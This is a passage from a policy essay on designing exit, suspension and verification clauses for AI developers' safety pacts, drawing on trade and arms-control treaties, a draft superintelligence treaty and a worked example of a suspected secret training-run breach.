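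| Price of suspension | Complies | Suspends | Leaves for good | Chance it is still a party after ten quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% of quarters | 90% of quarters | Never | 100% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% | Never | 100% |
| 7 | 70% | 30% | Never | 100% |
| 9 | 80% until it leaves | Never | 20% chance each quarter | 11% |

If leaving the pact costs a company 8 and suspending its commitments costs only 1, the company will suspend routinely and the pact will hardly restrain it. If suspending costs 9, the company will never use the escape clause, because leaving costs less. It will comply until the first quarter in which complying costs more than 8, and then leave. The best price for suspension is therefore just below the cost of leaving.

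The drafters can't observe the cost of leaving, and it changes. If a company comes to expect that somebody will soon win the AI race, its cost of leaving might fall from 8 to 6. A price of 7 would then be too high, and the company would have a 40% chance of leaving each quarter. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, too, parties that value the future less need a lower price for escape. It seems safer to begin with a price that is somewhat too low. The parties can raise it if they see one another suspending too often, but changing the price won't bring back a company that has already left.

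Trade law offers some rough evidence that governments use an escape clause less when they must compensate those it hurts. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a government that uses the main escape clause to protect an industry must compensate the exporters it hurts or face equivalent retaliation. A government that imposes anti-dumping duties on goods sold abroad at unfairly low prices has no such obligation. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments worldwide had used the anti-dumping rules more than two thousand times since 1970. American industries brought only 92 cases under their country's escape-clause law between 1975 and 1990, and 13 of them won protection. The comparison fits the model but proves little by itself, because the first figure covers many more countries and a longer period.

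In the model, a government pays the price of exit voluntarily and publicly to show the other governments that it means to return. The institution only has to confirm the payment, not enforce it. A developer could likewise pay into a fund for independent safety research.

Still, escape clauses suit only some AI duties. A tariff mainly hurts foreign exporters, whom a government can compensate, but a dangerous model could hurt millions of people outside the agreement. Suspending an audit report's deadline in 30% of quarters may be tolerable, but suspending safeguards against biological weapons that often would not be. Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT agreements on nuclear arms had no escape clause.

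### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed exit terms yet written for AI are in a treaty between governments proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitors those above 10^22.

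The draft agreement has no end date. A country may withdraw on the same grounds as from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it must give 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year it must prove that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It has to hand over or disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Once it leaves, other countries may still impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

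A country that left under these terms would lose its membership and most of its AI industry but remain subject to the main prohibition. The right to withdraw is therefore close to nominal. Scher and colleagues intend this because they fear that one country's exit would start a race, and they acknowledge that the terms go beyond the precedents they found. By Helfer's reasoning, fewer governments will join as a result. In the conference version of the paper, Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

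Finke proposes easier exit terms for an agreement to limit the computing power used to train AI. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A party could withdraw because of extraordinary events on four months' notice, a shorter period than in most of the 86 agreements analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010).

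The two proposals use the notice period for different purposes. Scher and colleagues want a year to dismantle the departing country's chips. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement could acquire enough chips to catch up, and chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Members could then leave before the outsider overtook them. A pact among companies is closer to Finke's case, because companies have rivals outside the pact and no means of disarming a former partner.

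### What a clause for developers has to cover

Many treaties have a participation threshold, so their duties begin only when enough parties have joined. The Paris Agreement needed 55 countries that together produced 55% of the world's emissions. A threshold reassures early signatories that they won't be holding back alone, but a high one gives each potential member a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states and has never come into force because some of them refused.

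A minimum number of participants makes more sense for a promise to slow down, which puts a developer at a disadvantage if it acts alone, than for a promise to hire an auditor, which is useful whatever others do. The pact also needs a second number, below which the duty to slow down ends, or the last two members might still be holding back while everyone else races. The second number should be lower than the first, because if six developers took part and both numbers were six, a single exit would end the restraint for all of them.

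Lists of permitted reasons for withdrawal are less useful than they appear. Arms-control treaties often require a state to name the extraordinary events that justify leaving, but let it decide for itself whether they have occurred. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush complained that it hindered the development of missile defences, which the treaty was meant to limit. A better rule for companies would let them leave for any reason after a notice period, but require a verified reason for suspending a duty immediately.

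An independent verifier should decide whether a rival has broken the pact. Scher and colleagues set good deadlines for this. An accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours, explain itself within five days, and admit inspectors within 24 hours of the agreement's Executive Council approving an inspection. The approval step is weak because the council initially consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Both countries could also rely on their intelligence agencies, which companies don't have. In a pact among developers, neither the accuser nor the accused should vote on whether to investigate.

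Some duties should survive an exit. Under the Geneva Conventions, a state that announces its withdrawal during a war remains a party until peace has returned and it has released and sent home the people the conventions protect. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. Similarly, a departing AI developer should keep the safeguards on models it trained as a member, since people will go on using those models. It should also continue to report serious incidents for a time, because other developers may have similar models with the same fault. Helfer (2010), in *Exiting Custom*, adds that a departing state remains responsible for violations it committed before its exit took effect.

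The clause should let developers rejoin. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization, which had no rule allowing them to leave. When they returned a few years later, they accepted the organisation's view that they had only been inactive. Members can also use re-entry to seek better terms. Several Caribbean countries left a human rights treaty and tried to rejoin with an exception for the death penalty. A developer could also leave to release one model and rejoin the next day, so the clause should require a waiting period and the same terms for everyone.

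### A model clause

The clause below is for an imagined pact among six developers. Each promises to have outside evaluators approve a model's safeguards before release, to publish audits and to report serious incidents. Each also accepts a pace limit and will not start a training run above an agreed size before an agreed date. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The pace limit begins when five of the six developers have signed and stops if fewer than four remain. All other duties begin when a developer signs. The pact lasts two years unless the parties renew it.
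2. A party may leave by publishing a dated notice with its reasons and sending it to the other parties and the verifier. The exit takes effect after 90 days. Others that give notice within 30 days of the first may leave on the same date. If a party revokes its notice, the elapsed days do not count towards a later one.
3. A party may publish an audit up to 60 days late if it announces the delay beforehand and pays 0.1% of its revenue for those days into a fund for independent safety research. It may not suspend any safeguard in this way. The parties review the price every year.
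4. A party that suspects a breach gives its evidence to the verifier in confidence. The accused party answers within five days and admits the verifier within ten. Within 30 days, the verifier reports that it found a breach, found none or could not tell. Refusing to admit the verifier counts as a breach. No party may punish an employee for giving evidence.
5. If the verifier finds a breach of the pace limit, the other parties may suspend that limit until the verifier confirms that the run has stopped and the resulting model is out of use. They must keep all their other duties.
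6. A party that leaves must report serious incidents for another two years and let the evaluators finish their current reports. Any model whose training began before the exit must keep its approved safeguards, or obtain approval before release. The party remains responsible for earlier breaches.
7. A former party may rejoin after six months on the same terms as everyone else, once the evaluators have approved the safeguards on models that it trained while outside.

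Based on Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a 60-day delay under the third paragraph would cost about $11 million, which is not much for such a company. But developers have faced so few consequences for leaving pledges that a much higher cost might lead them to leave the commitment.

### A suspected secret breach

Suppose Arden, Brook and Calder belong to this pact with three other developers. On 1 March, a former Arden employee tells Calder that Arden has been training a model above the size limit since January, on chips it rents abroad. Calder has its own large training run ready to start.

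Calder is not allowed to start its larger run that day. It sends the evidence to the verifier, and Arden has until 6 March to answer and until 11 March to open its systems. The verifier must report by 31 March. If it finds a breach, Calder and the other innocent parties may begin their larger runs immediately, but they still need approval before they release the resulting models. To restore the limit, Arden must stop its run and take the model out of use, because stopping the run alone would leave it with a model that has a two- or three-month head start.

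If the verifier finds no breach, Calder stays bound. Calder learns the result but none of Arden's technical details, so it gains little by accusing Arden just to spy on it.

A result of "could not tell" is difficult for Calder, which then has no right to suspend the limit even though its suspicion may be correct. It can give notice on 31 March and leave on 29 June. It would have been more cautious to give notice on 1 March, when it first complained. Calder could then have left on 30 May, or revoked the notice if the verifier had cleared Arden. However, the other companies would have seen the notice and might have prepared to leave too.

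Waiting for the verifier is frustrating for Calder, but it prevents many mistakes. Suppose that a quarter of such suspicions are correct, and that the verifier recognises 80% of real breaches and wrongly finds a breach in 2% of innocent cases. Out of 100 suspicions, it would on average confirm 20 of the 25 correct ones and 1.5 of the 75 mistaken ones, so about 93% of the breaches it confirmed would be real. If companies could act on suspicion alone, three-quarters of their responses would be to breaches that never happened.

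### Weak points

The 80% detection rate is probably optimistic. An evaluator inside Arden's offices might never learn about chips that Arden rents through another company. Scher and colleagues rely on chip tracking, intelligence agencies and asylum for whistleblowers to find secret training runs, and private companies can offer none of these. The pact could require each developer to list all the computing power it owns or rents, so that a hidden cluster would at least be a clear breach once someone found it. The verifier would also depend on the parties for money and access. It would need funding for the full two years in advance, so that no member could punish it for an unwelcome finding.

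The surviving duties are hard to enforce for a similar reason. A party that pays to delay an audit wants to stay on good terms with the others, but a company that has left for good may not care. Writing these duties into each developer's contract with its evaluators would help, because the contract would remain enforceable after the developer left the pact.

Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to the pace limit. The subscribers who sued four developers in September had to infer an agreement from public remarks, whereas this pact would be a signed agreement to slow down, with a response to any developer that didn't. The developers could adopt the duties on safeguards, audits and incidents first, and add to the first paragraph that the pace limit begins only after governments legally permit it. Permission might take years, and the rest of the pact would be worth having in the meantime.

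The clause is least effective against developers that never joined, because the verifier has no access to them. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months. If members made no progress under the pace limit and Chinese developers continued at their usual speed, a member would have to give its 90 days' notice after about four months to avoid being overtaken. Members would still improve their models in other ways, so they might wait longer, but a two-year pace limit without any Chinese developers would probably end early. Scher and colleagues consider both countries' participation essential to any agreement for a similar reason. Companies could make that participation part of the threshold for starting the pace limit, but then the limit might never start.
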